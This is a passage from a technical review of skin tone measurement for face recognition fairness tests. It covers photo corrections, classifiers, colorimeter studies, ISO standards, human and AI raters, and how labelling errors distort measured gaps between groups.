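Later work still has trouble with the same ambiguity. *High-Fidelity Facial Albedo Estimation via Texture Quantization* (2024) trained its model on uncontrolled photographs in which some skin colours were rare, and its errors on the same test were larger for the lightest and darkest skin. *WildCap* (2025) reconstructs a face from a 30-second phone video, which contains far more information than a single photograph, but a person or other software must still supply the skin tone. In *Learning a Delighting Prior for Facial Appearance Capture in the Wild* (2026), two versions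 of a network that removes lighting predicted different skin tones because their training data differed. A later processing step brought the two into agreement, but both could still be wrong.

### Classifiers trained on human labels

Another approach skips the correction and trains a network to predict the label directly. Matias and colleagues did this with SkinToneNet, which predicts labels on the Monk Skin Tone scale. Their 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people came from existing face collections. All photographs of the same person carried the same label, so the network had to learn to give the same answer under different lighting.

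Matias and colleagues also measured the effect of splitting the photographs by person. When they split the photographs at random instead, SkinToneNet was within one step of the label about 94% of the time on the ordinary test set, but only 54% on people it had never been trained on. With the split by person, the figures were 90% and 85%. All four figures give extra weight to rare skin tones. With the split by person, a version given only the skin pixels scored 76% on the ordinary test set, so the rest of the picture seems to help.

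The next table uses plain percentages without that weighting. The human row compares three annotators on 1,000 of the people.

| Photographs | Exact match | Within one step |
|---|---|---|
| New people from the same collections | 43% | 87% |
| The 19 people photographed by Schumann and colleagues | 40% | 86% |
| FACET, a fairness test set | 27% | 70% |
| Casual Conversations v2, a fairness test set | 26% | 71% |
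| Human annotators compared with each other | 38.8% | 88% |
| Guessing | 10% | 28% |

The network's predictions match the labels on its own collections about as often as people's labels match each other. It performs worse on the two outside test sets, which other annotators labelled. Harsh shadows, wrong exposure and strong colour casts still cause errors of two or more steps.

The target in all these tests is human judgement of photographs, not measured skin colour. One collection, CASIA Face Africa, supplied the most people in the four darkest steps, so the network could have partly learned to treat the look of that collection's cameras and rooms as a sign of dark skin. Matias and colleagues found that the network's output depended mostly on the face and nearby skin, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

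Raw pixel colours also matched human labels poorly in a second dataset with varied lighting. For *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) collected 7,299 images in six classes from pale to dark, keeping only those on which at least four of six annotators agreed. ITA calculated from the largest cluster of skin pixels gave the right class for 24.8% of the images, compared with 17% for guessing. Five general-purpose image-and-text models from 2024 and early 2025 scored 40% to 49% and tended to predict lighter classes. A classifier that Lu trained on the dataset reached 74.2%, and 2.2% of its answers were wrong by more than one class.

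An image generator made about three-quarters of the images in TrueSkin, so they show no real people whose skin could be measured. Removing images that annotators disagreed on made the test easier. On a separate collection of medical photographs, the classifier was right 30.6% of the time and within one class 78.9% of the time, but that collection uses the Fitzpatrick scale, which does not match Lu's classes exactly.

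### Which corrections work on archived photographs

Most fairness tests use photographs taken years earlier for another purpose. The table shows which corrections an evaluator can still apply to them.

| Correction | What it needs | Use on archived photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grey scaling | A grey surface in the same light as the face | Yes, if the surface is in the picture |
| Matrix from a colour chart | A chart photographed with the same camera, settings and lamps | Only if somebody photographed one |
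| Matrix from a reference camera | Pictures of the same people, taken with both cameras | Rarely |
| White of the eye | Large, sharp pictures of open eyes | Close portraits only |
| TRUST | The uncropped photograph | Yes, with an average ITA error of about 14° in tests |
| SkinToneNet | A colour photograph | Yes, but the result is an estimate of a human label |

Grey scaling can help even if nobody recorded how much light the wall reflects. If every photograph shows the same wall, the evaluator can scale each one until the walls match. This removes differences in light between the photographs, but the absolute lightness of the skin remains unknown.

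An evaluator should apply the same correction to the whole collection where possible. Suppose one agency supplied mugshots taken against grey walls, another supplied snapshots, and the people in the two sets mostly differ in skin colour. Using the wall to correct the mugshots and a neural network to correct the snapshots would add any difference between the two methods' results to the measured difference in skin colour between the groups.

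## Checking image readings against a skin colorimeter

Few of the studies behind the corrections in the previous section compared their results with the person's actual skin. A colorimeter allows this comparison because it measures everyone under the same conditions. Howard and colleagues compared colorimeter readings from 345 people with thousands of photographs of the same faces. Their results indicate how closely lightness in a photograph follows the lightness of the skin, and how controlled the photography must be for the two to agree closely.

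### Taking a reading

Pressing the DSM III Colormeter against the skin shuts out room light and fixes the distance and angle between its lamps, its sensor and the skin. The light E(λ) and the shading factor S in the pixel equation are then the same for everyone, so a difference in readings indicates a difference in skin.

In the laboratory of Cook and colleagues, which tests biometric systems for the US Department of Homeland Security, staff calibrate the colorimeter twice a day on a white plate from the manufacturer. The plate's colour is known, so it serves as a reference, as a grey wall does in a photograph. The staff read both cheekbones and the backs of both hands of each volunteer in quick succession, then wipe the device with rubbing alcohol before the next person. They convert the readings to CIELAB for standard daylight and average the left and right sides.

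The two sides of a face differ by an average ΔE of 3.5, close to the 3.3 between the two hands. Some of this difference is probably real, because sun, make-up and blood flow vary across the face. The rest comes from where the operator places the device and how firmly they press it. Each reading covers a patch only about 3 mm across, so a freckle can alter it. If the sides differ by 3.5, the average of the two readings lies 1.75 from each, but it describes only two small patches, whereas software usually averages skin from much more of the face.

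### How well the instruments agree

Skin colour instruments range from a few hundred dollars to more than ten thousand. Gordon, Branigan and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Measuring Skin Color in Surveys*, compared three of them on 102 students in a room with grey walls and fixed lighting:

- the Konica Minolta CM-700d, a spectrophotometer (a device that measures reflectance across the whole visible spectrum) costing about $14,000
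- the Labby, an open-source spectrophotometer in a 3D-printed case, costing about $1,200
- the Nix Pro 2, a pocket colorimeter made for paint and design, costing $349

The table gives the correlation and agreement for each pair of readings. Correlation is high when both readings put people in the same order, while agreement, measured by an intraclass correlation, is high only when the values themselves match. If one device always read 3 units lighter than another, the correlation would be perfect but the agreement would not.

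| Readings compared | L* correlation | L* agreement | a* correlation | a* agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konica Minolta, cheek, twice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Konica Minolta, cheek, larger and smaller opening | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Konica Minolta and Nix, cheek | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Konica Minolta and Labby, cheek | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Konica Minolta, cheek and forehead | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
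| Konica Minolta, cheek and inner arm | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Each device gave consistent repeat readings. Even the two cheaper ones reached an agreement of 0.95 or more on lightness. Gordon and colleagues conclude that one or two readings per site are enough. They trained their staff to press evenly and avoid veins and freckles.

The devices mostly agreed on the order of people from light to dark, but their readings differed. The Labby tended to read lighter and yellower than the Konica Minolta, and the Nix darker and less yellow. Redness was much less reliable. The larger opening gave redder readings, probably because red light travels further sideways under the skin than blue, so more of it comes out beyond the edge of a small opening. The redness of a person's cheek was also almost unrelated to the redness of their inner arm.

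These results support measuring lightness with any of the three devices, as long as an evaluator uses the same one throughout. They are weak evidence for very dark skin, because only three of the students identified as Black. The study did not test the DSM III.

A shift in L* matters when the evaluator sorts people into fixed classes, since 3 units can turn "intermediate" into "tan". Gordon and colleagues' readings from students reached an L* of about 80. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) reports DSM III readings from the faces of more than 1,000 volunteers, and the lightest was 66. The groups differed, and the students' readings included the inner arm, which is lighter. But part of the gap may come from the instruments, so class limits that suit one device may not suit another.

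### Photographs of 345 measured people

In May 2019, 181 volunteers who identified as Black and 164 who identified as White came to the Maryland Test Facility, a biometrics laboratory. Nine face-capture devices took 2,778 pictures of them, and staff took the colorimeter readings on the same day. Howard and colleagues added 3,584 pictures of the same people that the laboratory had taken on various devices over the previous one to five years. All of these were taken in one location with standard office lighting. A trained operator also photographed each person with a single webcam in front of a neutral grey background.

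For every picture, software found the face, placed a circular mask over it, dropped outlying pixels and averaged the rest. The researchers converted that average to CIELAB and kept only L*, the lightness value, so the study doesn't test hue or the individual typology angle (ITA).

The difference between a person's lightest and darkest picture averaged 38 units of L* for Black volunteers and 39 for White volunteers, while the averages of the two groups were only 13 units apart.

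That comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because a range depends only on the two most extreme pictures and tends to grow as more are added. Each person had about 18 pictures, and if a person's readings follow a normal distribution, a range of 38 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. An error of 10 units is still large enough to move the example skin from brown to intermediate.

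Howard and colleagues then tested how well lightness separated the two groups. They set a threshold at which the share of Black volunteers on the lighter side equalled the share of White volunteers on the darker side. That share was 9.8% with the colorimeter and 32.2% with the 6,362 pictures from the nine devices and the earlier years. Guessing would give 50%. If lightness is normally distributed in both groups, the group averages are 2.6 standard deviations apart in the colorimeter readings but only 0.9 apart in the pictures.

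### Controlling the day, the device and the background

The researchers next removed sources of variation to see which ones mattered. Using only pictures from the test day ruled out tanning, ageing and other skin changes over the years. It also reduced the number of devices to nine, but the differences between them remained.

To remove those differences, the researchers adjusted each reading by the average for its device:

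adjusted L* = L* − average for the device + average for all pictures

Suppose one device gives an average L* of 60, another gives 40, and the average of all pictures is 50. A person who reads 63 on the first device and 43 on the second then gets 53 on both.

The adjustment is fair only if every device photographed a similar mix of people. That was the case here. The nine devices produced just under 90% of the pictures they would have produced if each had photographed every person once, and the share was the same for Black and White volunteers. In an archive where one office photographed mostly lighter-skinned people and another mostly darker-skinned people, subtracting each device's average would erase part of the real difference between the two groups. The evaluator also has to know which device took each picture.

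Adjusting for the device improved the readings more than any other single step, both in separating the groups and in narrowing the range of readings for each person. Because the room's lighting stayed the same, the study cannot show whether changing the device affects readings more than changing the light.

For the webcam pictures, the researchers instead subtracted the L* of the grey background from the L* of the face, an approximation that works well in steady light. They then added a constant to bring the values back to a normal level, which doesn't change how people rank or the correlation with the colorimeter.

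The table gives the correlation between L* from the pictures and L* from the colorimeter. The last column is an estimate for people within one racial group. It matters because race alone accounted for 72% of the variance in colorimeter lightness, so even a crude reading that merely separates the groups would correlate well in this sample. If the errors in the pictures are equally large for everyone and unrelated to skin colour, an overall correlation r corresponds to a correlation within one group of

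√(0.28 / (0.28 + 1/r² − 1))

where 0.28 is the share of variance that race does not account for.

| Pictures | Held constant | Correlation, everyone | Estimated correlation, one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test day and earlier years, many devices | Room | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Test day, adjusted for device | Room, day, device | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| One webcam, adjusted for background | Room, day, device, background | 0.92 | 0.78 |

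A correlation of 0.92 is good enough to put people in order from light to dark across the whole sample. It is less adequate for testing whether errors rise with darkness within a group of only Black people. The last step introduced a trained operator and a different camera as well as the grey background, so the background alone may not explain the improvement. A correlation also doesn't show whether the values themselves are right, and Howard and colleagues accordingly describe the webcam method as a measure of relative skin tone.

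Sorting people by race using background-adjusted lightness from the webcam images put 8% in the wrong group, compared with 9.8% using the colorimeter. The difference is about six people out of 345, and a reading can separate the groups well without measuring skin colour accurately, so this result doesn't show that the webcam is more accurate.

### Mugshots with colours that no measured face had

Howard and colleagues ran the same software on 1,053 mugshots of 413 people from a collection published by the US standards agency NIST. Nobody had measured these people's skin, so the researchers could check accuracy only by how well the readings sorted people by race. Readings from the mugshots sorted them slightly better than readings from unadjusted pictures taken on the test day, but worse than readings from pictures adjusted for the device. The mugshots generally gave lower lightness readings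 for both groups.

Readings of the same person also varied less in the mugshots than in the laboratory pictures. This is weak evidence that mugshots are more consistent, because the collection has between two and three pictures per person, and the range across so few pictures tends to be smaller.

Vemury and Sirotin propose a check that needs neither race labels nor measurements of the people photographed. It starts from the colours that the DSM III recorded on real faces:

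| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| L* | 23 | 66 |
| a* | 5 | 26 |
| b* | 2 | 28 |
| Hue angle | 6° | 74° |

The evaluator counts how many pictures in a dataset have a face colour within the natural range. About 60% of the NIST mugshots did, and the rest show skin colours that the colorimeter did not find on any of the more than 1,000 people measured.

An image can pass this check and still give the wrong skin colour. In the exposure examples, the lighter face fell from an L* of 66 to 36 in front of a white wall, and 36 is a natural value for someone with darker skin. The check can therefore find datasets with serious colour errors, but it cannot show that the others have none. It also depends on the instrument used to define the range. A device that reads lighter than the DSM III would set a higher upper limit.

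### Sunburn answers against measured lightness

The 345 volunteers also gave their Fitzpatrick skin type (FST) on a paper form. They chose the description that best matched their skin, from type I (always burns, never tans) to type VI (never burns, deeply pigmented).

Black volunteers most often chose type VI and White volunteers type III. Howard and colleagues measured how well the answers matched the colorimeter readings with Kendall's τ, which compares people two at a time. It is 1 if the person with the higher type always has the darker skin, and 0 if that person is lighter as often as darker.

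Across all 345 people, τ between skin type and lightness was 0.51, compared with 0.68 for race alone. Within each racial group, τ for skin type fell to 0.23. Excluding ties, the person who chose the higher type was darker in about 62% of pairs from the same group, against 50% expected by chance.

The lightness readings show the same pattern. Skin type accounted for 48% of their variance, race for 72%, and the two together for 77%. Lightness still easily separated people from different racial groups who chose the same skin type. Even within type III, where the groups overlapped most, the colorimeter threshold put only 10% of people in the wrong group.

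Most of the apparent link between skin type and lightness therefore arose because Black and White volunteers chose different types. Even if an evaluator interviewed everyone properly, grouping them by FST would give something close to a race label, with a little extra information about colour. The sample had only two racial groups, so the figures might differ in a population where skin colour varies more continuously.

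### CHROMA-FIT

Howard and colleagues did not release their photographs, so other researchers could not test new methods on them. In *The CHROMA-FIT Dataset* (2024), Pangelinan, Merino and colleagues released about 2,300 pictures of 209 people whose skin they had measured. They describe the collection as the first public one of its kind.

Each person stood for 11 pictures with the same model of camera. Six were indoors in office lighting, from about 4 metres, and five were outdoors from about 10 metres, in whatever light there was during the two weeks of collection. Both sets show the face from five angles. Each person went outside straight after the indoor session, so a change in their colour between the two sets comes from the light and the camera settings, not from a tan.

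The researchers measured the forehead and the forearm with two instruments, the DSM III and the Pantone CAPSURE. The CAPSURE is a tool for matching colours in print and paint. It averages four measurements and returns the nearest of 3,000 stock colours, so it cannot record colours between them. Sometimes the nearest match made little sense for skin, such as a glossy paint.

Pangelinan and colleagues gave each person one label by putting every reading into an ITA class and taking the most common class, or the median if two tied. They did the same for the Monk Skin Tone scale, leaving out the DSM III for one person because of an apparent calibration fault. This method counts readings from an arm as much as those from a forehead, and readings from a paint tool as much as those from a skin instrument. For face recognition, the dataset's separate DSM III forehead readings are a better record of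 the face's current colour, including any make-up and sunscreen.

Most participants fell in the light and intermediate ITA classes and on step 5 of the Monk scale. Few or none were at either end, and the researchers plan to recruit more people there. CHROMA-FIT is therefore useful for testing methods on medium skin but of little use for the darkest skin, where exposure errors tend to be largest. The paper does not test how well any image-based method reproduces the colorimeter readings.

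### What the ISO standards ask of testers

ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024), one of two international standards that bear on skin colour in face images, covers tests for differences between demographic groups. Sirotin and Howard, two of the researchers behind the 345-person study, co-edited it, according to Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved*.

The standard gives skin lightness as an example of a continuous variable. Testers may divide such a variable into groups, or they may use a separate calculation that works on the continuous values, so they don't have to choose class limits. They must state in the test plan how they will measure each variable.

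In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Testers should record each person's group when they collect the images, which fits taking a colorimeter reading on the day of the photograph. The standard advises against inferring the group from the image under test but does not forbid it. If testers have no independent source for the group, they should use other techniques, and they *shall* document how the method of taking the images could affect the label. ISO now lists the standard for revision, so these rules may change.

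ISO/IEC 29794-5 (2025) covers picture quality. Software that follows it scores a portrait on properties such as brightness, exposure, dynamic range (the spread between dark and bright areas) and natural colour, and it includes a conversion to CIELAB. The scores measure how closely the picture resembles a model passport-style portrait, and an operator can use them to decide whether to retake the picture. The final draft names the open-source program Open Face Image Quality (OFIQ) as the reference implementation.

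None of these scores measures the person's skin, although some depend on it. Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, ran all the standard's measures on three face collections. They labelled 902 people by hand on the Monk scale, because they knew of no reliable automatic method, and used existing labels for 19 more. The overall quality score and most of the others showed no clear differences by skin tone. Scores for average brightness and dynamic range were lower for darker skin, especially for brightness.

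An evaluator who discards pictures with low brightness scores before a fairness test would therefore discard more pictures of darker-skinned people. The remaining pictures of them would tend to have extra light on the face, so skin colour readings from those pictures would be too light.

eu-LISA, the European Union agency that runs its border and visa databases, goes further than Kabbani and colleagues. In its answers to common questions about OFIQ, it calls demographic variability in the under- and over-exposure measures a known fact, and says that the next version of the program will include new algorithms for them.

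## Using human raters instead of pixel values

An evaluator can also show each photograph to people and ask which step of a skin colour scale fits best. Viewers can see the background, the clothes and the whites of the eyes, and may use these to allow for a dim or overexposed picture. But they also form an impression of the person's race, which can change how light or dark they judge the skin to be.

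### Eight faces, three cameras

Cook and colleagues tested both effects on people whose skin they had measured with the DSM III colorimeter. They chose four people who identified as Black and four who identified as White. Both groups included men and women, and people with lighter and darker skin. For each person they used three pictures from the same day, taken with three cameras and chosen to cover a range of exposures.

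The raters were 1,523 volunteers working on tablets. Each saw one picture of each of the eight people, from a randomly chosen camera, and picked the colour that best matched the person's complexion from a palette on a grey background. About half used the Monk Skin Tone (MST) scale and half the Colorimetric Skin Tone (CST) scale, so each picture received roughly 250 ratings on each scale.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicted each rating from the camera, the race and gender of the rater, and the race, gender and measured skin colour of the person in the picture. To compare these influences, they converted each one to units of L* (measured lightness). One step on the CST scale corresponded to 6.1 units, so a camera that moved ratings by 0.65 of a step had the same effect as skin 3.9 units darker. The table compares two of the cameras with the third, camera B.

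| Camera | L* of the faces in the pictures | Shift in CST ratings, in L* | Shift in MST ratings, in L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.1 lighter | 1.8 lighter | 2.7 lighter |
| E | 21.7 darker | 3.9 darker | 2.4 darker |

Without correction, skin colour measured from the images would come out 21.7 units darker for everyone photographed with camera E, enough to move the example skin from brown to dark. The raters corrected for 82% of that difference on the CST scale and 89% on the MST scale. Cook and colleagues report only how the cameras differed in lightness, so we cannot tell from this result how well people correct for a coloured lamp or a white balance error.

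### Race and perceived lightness

Raters judged White people to be lighter than Black people with the same measured lightness (L*). The gap was 2.2 steps on the CST scale, equivalent to a difference of 13.3 units of L*, and 2.1 steps on the MST scale, equivalent to 17.6 units.

On the CST scale, the average rating was below 4 for every picture of a White person and above 4 for every picture of a Black person. The MST ratings split the same way around 5. The two groups overlapped in measured lightness, and the lightness of the faces in the pictures did not separate them either.

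Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all showed this effect. The rater's race mattered much less. Black raters gave somewhat lighter ratings than White raters, by 2.1 units of L* on the CST scale and 2.7 on the MST scale. The difference was most noticeable for the two lightest-skinned Black people they rated.

The exact size of the race effect is uncertain because the estimate comes from only eight faces. The model's confidence interval is narrow, 2.0 to 2.3 steps on the CST scale, because there were many raters, but another eight faces might give a different figure. Other evidence supports the direction of the effect. Cook and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologists Levin and Banaji in which perceived race changed how light people thought greyscale faces were. Krishnapriya and colleagues suspected the same effect in their mugshot ratings.

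The race effect may partly explain why raters seemed good at allowing for differences between cameras. Someone who judges skin colour partly by race will give similar answers whichever camera took the picture, because facial features change little with exposure. This can't be the whole explanation, since ratings still followed measured lightness after the model had accounted for race. But the experiment does not separate the influence of race from that of skin lightness. Doing so would require faces whose race viewers cannot guess.

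### Rating one's own skin

Cook and colleagues also asked 1,747 people to rate their own skin, a method that needs no camera. Participants used the MST and CST palettes, then picked a Fitzpatrick skin type (FST) description. The researchers compared the answers with colorimeter readings from the backs of the participants' hands.

| Scale | L* equal to one step | Variance in answers explained by the model | Gap between White and Black raters with equally light skin, in L* | Effect of a white background, in L* |
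|---|---|---|---|---|
| FST | 14.7 | 30% | 4.7 | not tested |
| MST | 7.4 | 57% | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| CST | 4.9 | 61% | 6.0 | 5.5 |

White raters rated their own skin as lighter than Black raters with the same skin measurements rated theirs. The gap is a half to a third as large as in the picture study, so the race effect is weaker when people judge themselves.

The white background made people choose lighter colours, by 1.1 steps on the CST scale and 0.7 on the MST scale. A colour looks darker against white than against grey, so people need a lighter patch to get the same match. Answers also differed by almost 3 units of L* between the two test sites, possibly because of the room lighting. The tablet screens were uncalibrated, as they usually are in annotation work. An evaluator can easily control the background colour, but not the room lighting or screen of a rater who works from home.

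### How the CST scale was built

To build the CST palette from their colorimeter readings, Cook and colleagues described each reading by lightness, hue angle and chroma, which is the strength of the colour:

Chroma = √(a*² + b*²)

They then fitted two curves that give the typical hue and chroma of skin at each lightness:

Hue = β₀ + β₁L* + β₂L*²

Chroma = γ₀ + γ₁L* + γ₂L*²

Finally, they read the hue and chroma off the curves at the palette's ten lightness values, which are about 5.6 units apart. a* is the chroma times the cosine of the hue angle, and b* is the chroma times the sine.

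Because the steps are even, a perfect rater would move one step for every 5.6 units of L*. People in the two studies came close, moving one step per 4.9 units for their own skin and 6.1 for faces in pictures. Cook and colleagues also compared each palette colour with the average measured colour of the faces that received it. The colour difference (ΔE) was below 15 for all ten CST steps but only for steps 6 to 9 on the MST scale, so the lighter MST colours match real skin poorly.

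A ΔE just under 15 is still about seven times a barely visible difference. The test also favours the CST scale, because the same laboratory built it and graded both scales with the same model of colorimeter. The palette has only one hue for each lightness, so raters cannot use it to record that one person is redder or yellower than another with equally light skin.

### Raters in five countries

Schumann and colleagues studied how consistently people apply the MST scale, using their pictures of 19 people. Ellis Monk, who devised the scale, picked the picture that best represented each person's skin and approved a label for it. The researchers paired each chosen picture with one of the same person in worse light.

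They first recruited ten professional photographers, five in India and five in the United States. In a pilot, dermatologists had tended to guess at the colour of skin hidden under clothing, while photographers judged the skin in the picture and allowed for the light. In both countries, the photographers' median rating was within one step of Monk's label for more than 83% of pictures.

The photographers in India rated one person at steps 3 to 5, while those in the United States chose 5 to 7. The difference between the two groups' ratings was statistically significant for three of the 36 pictures. With 36 tests at the usual 5% level, about two would be significant by chance, so this result alone is weak evidence that location matters.

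In the second, much larger study, trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana rated all 1,515 pictures and 86,809 faces in 41,471 web photographs, with five ratings per region. Schumann and colleagues used an intraclass correlation to measure agreement within each region. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the people pictured rather than from the raters.

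| Pictures | Intraclass correlation, lowest to highest region |
|---|---|
| Monk's chosen pictures | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| The same people in worse light | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| Web photographs | 0.88 to 0.91 |

Annotators within a region agreed well, but ratings differed systematically between regions. These differences were modest, since each region's median rating was on average less than one step from Monk's label. The median across all five regions was within one step of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people, and was equally close in good and poor light.

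Schumann and colleagues recommend at least ten ratings per picture, two from each of five regions, particularly for difficult pictures. Five are probably enough for good pictures, and the usual practice is three. The crowdsourced ratings cost about $780,000, or roughly 35 cents per rating if every face received all 25. At that rate, ten ratings for each of 10,000 photographs would cost about $35,000.

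The researchers advise against the cheaper method of matching average skin pixels to the nearest MST colour, which disagreed with Monk's labels when they tried it. Their automatic skin detector included some of the background and missed parts of faces, particularly dark ones. Each MST colour only illustrates its category, and the rater has to judge how such skin would look in a particular picture's light. Cook and colleagues' measurements also show that the lighter MST colours are far from real skin colours, so even a perfectly lit photograph of a light-skinned person could be closest to the wrong one.

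### Does a photograph look like the person?

*Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of photographs with ratings of the same skin in person, using 64 patients at a New York cancer centre. Two raters judged marked places on each patient's body in a room with standard lighting. On the MST scale, their agreement was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. With the Pantone SkinTone Guide, which has 138 colours, it was 0.45 for lightness and 0.37 for undertone, so more choices made ratings less consistent.

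At least four weeks later, one of the raters judged photographs of the same patients. The ratings from photographs in ordinary white light were 0.70 steps lighter than that rater's ratings in the clinic. That difference equals about 6 units of L* at the rate in Cook and colleagues' picture study. Ratings from photographs taken through crossed polarising filters, which remove shine, were only 0.15 steps darker than the clinic ratings. Shine on skin may therefore mislead people as well as software.

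Cropping a photograph may remove the clues that help people allow for the lighting. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales and its implications*, Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025) showed three annotators only the forehead or one cheek of 90 hospital patients. Each annotator saw every crop three times and gave consistent answers. Between annotators, however, the intraclass correlation on the MST scale was only 0.64 for the average of all three (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.85), which implies about 0.4 for a single annotator.

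The annotators ranked the patients in much the same order from light to dark but used different parts of the scale. Their ratings were also nearer the middle of the scale than the patients' own ratings. Part of this difference could be due to chance, because a patient who happens to choose too extreme a step will usually get a more moderate rating from others. The crops probably also hid many cues to race, but Cu and colleagues did not test whether this reduced the race effect.

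### Vision-language models as raters

Some researchers have asked general-purpose AI models to do the rating. The five models Lu tested mostly failed when asked for a skin colour in numbers, so Lu asked for a single word and mapped it to one of the six classes. The mapping counted "Black" as dark and "White" or "Caucasian" as light, so a model that named the person's race instead of judging skin colour could be marked correct. The models often called brown skin dark and rarely used the two middle classes.

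*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models on images from Casual Conversations, two collections of videos of people who agreed to take part. The models estimated each person's Fitzpatrick type, and an answer within one type of the collection's label counted as correct.

| Model | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
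| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 88% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 54% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 51% | 50% |
| Gemma 3n | 44% | 43% |

Elobaid used equal numbers of people from each group. The three smaller models did no better than a model that always answered type III, which would be counted as right for types II, III and IV, or about half the people. In the first collection, the smaller models were right for at most 5% of people with the two darkest types. Gemini performed far better, and newer models may improve on it.

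Human annotators labelled both collections, so a high score shows that a model imitates human raters, perhaps including their race effect. Neither Lu nor Elobaid compared the models' answers with colorimeter readings, so these tests don't show whether the models judge skin colour more accurately than people do.

### Why raters can agree and still be wrong

Averaging many ratings reduces the errors that differ between raters, but not the errors they share. Suppose a Black and a White person have equally light skin, but raters tend to place the White person 2.2 steps lighter, with individual ratings varying by about one step. With one rating of each person, the measured gap is 2.2 steps with an uncertainty of about 1.4. With 250 ratings of each, the uncertainty falls to 0.09, but the gap is still 2.2 steps.

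Recruiting raters from several regions can balance out regional differences, but not the race effect, which Cook and colleagues found in every group of raters. The raters still agreed closely, with intraclass correlations of 0.90 to 0.92 on the CST scale and 0.81 to 0.89 on the MST scale. A shared race effect raises these correlations, because it spreads the ratings of different people further apart without making the raters disagree.

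The intraclass correlation also depends on the range of skin tones in the sample. Matias and colleagues report 0.94 for annotators who chose the same MST step only 39% of the time, on a sample with equal numbers of people on all ten steps. Ratings spread evenly over ten steps have a variance of 8.25, so a correlation of 0.94 implies an error variance of about 0.54. If the same annotators rated equally well but saw only people spread evenly over steps 4, 5 and 6, where the variance is 0.67, the correlation would be 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.54), or 0.55.

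Testing the accuracy of human ratings requires measuring the skin, and the result depends on the instrument. Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, measured the foreheads of 52 people with two devices and also matched them to Pantone colours by eye. The average individual typology angle (ITA) was 26° for the colours matched by eye, 15° for the Delfin SkinColorCatch and −21° for the Nix Spectro 2. The matches were therefore 11° too light compared with the SkinColorCatch and 46° too light compared with the Nix. The two devices ranked people similarly, with a correlation of 0.91, so an evaluator can use either to check the order of the ratings but not their absolute level.

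### When ratings are the better choice

Human ratings suit photographs from many unknown cameras with no grey surface in view, because people discount much of the difference in exposure. They are most useful for comparing people of the same race, where the effect of race on the ratings should be roughly the same for everyone. They are also the right measure of how light or dark people perceive someone to be, which is what Schumann and colleagues set out to record.

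Corrected image-based readings are better than human ratings when one camera photographed everyone in steady light against a grey background, as in Howard and colleagues' webcam test. Ratings are a poor choice for separating the effect of skin colour from that of race, because they partly reflect race. To separate the two, an evaluator who can bring back even some of the people photographed should measure their skin and check whether raters give the same label to Black and White people with equal readings.

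## How label errors distort a fairness comparison

Labels from pixels and labels from human raters both put some people in the wrong group. The effect on a fairness test often depends more on the pattern of these errors than on their number. Random errors make a gap between groups look smaller. Errors that occur mainly in bad photographs can make a gap appear where none exists. Noise in a lightness reading can make an effect of lightness look like an effect of race. The face recognition error rates in the examples below are invented for illustration.

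### Random mislabelling shrinks a gap

As an illustration, suppose a system wrongly rejects 1% of mated pairs from lighter-skinned people and 3% from darker-skinned people. The groups are equal in size, and the labelling method moves a random 30% of each into the other. The false non-match rates then appear as:

- labelled lighter: 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 3% = 1.6%
- labelled darker: 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 1% = 2.4%

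The gap falls from 2 percentage points to 0.8, and the ratio from 3 to 1.5. Testing more people would make the estimates of 1.6% and 2.4% more precise, but would not bring them closer to 1% and 3%.

More generally, let p_L be the share of people labelled lighter who really are lighter, and p_D the share of people labelled darker who really are darker. Then

apparent gap = true gap × (p_L + p_D − 1)

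In the example the factor is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1, or 0.4. When groups differ in size, label errors can remove much of the measured gap even if most labels are right. If a collection has 9,000 lighter and 1,000 darker people and 10% of each get the wrong label, the group labelled "darker" contains 900 lighter and 900 darker people. Its false non-match rate then appears as 2%, and the gap is roughly halved.

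Label errors distort false match rates more, because both people in a non-mated pair must be labelled correctly. If 30% of the people in each of two equal-sized groups get the other group's label, only 49% of the pairs labelled as two darker people really are. Another 42% combine a lighter and a darker person, and 9% are two lighter people. If the true false match rates are 0.01% for lighter pairs, 0.03% for darker pairs and 0.002% for mixed pairs, the measured rates are 0.008% for pairs labelled lighter and 0.016% for pairs labelled darker, so the ratio drops from 3 to about 2.

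With three or more groups, random label errors can also create a gap between two of them. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, a review of research on occupational and environmental exposures, describes this exception. Suppose light, medium and dark groups of 1,000 people each have false non-match rates of 1%, 1% and 3%, and a random 300 people from the dark group are labelled "medium". The medium group's rate rises to about 1.5%, so the system seems to perform worse for it than for the light group.

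Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, prove that the overall spread between groups cannot grow if labelling errors move as many people from one group to another as they move back. They also tested the effect of wrong labels using the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their postal code, age and gender, then guessed the voter's race from name and address, as US regulators do when they lack data on race.

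About 81% of the guesses of race were right. By self-reported race, the average monthly premium was 2.66 higher for Black voters than for White voters. Xin and colleagues replaced each premium with the average for the voter's true group, so that wrong labels could change the gap only by mixing the groups. By guessed race, the gap was then 1.71.

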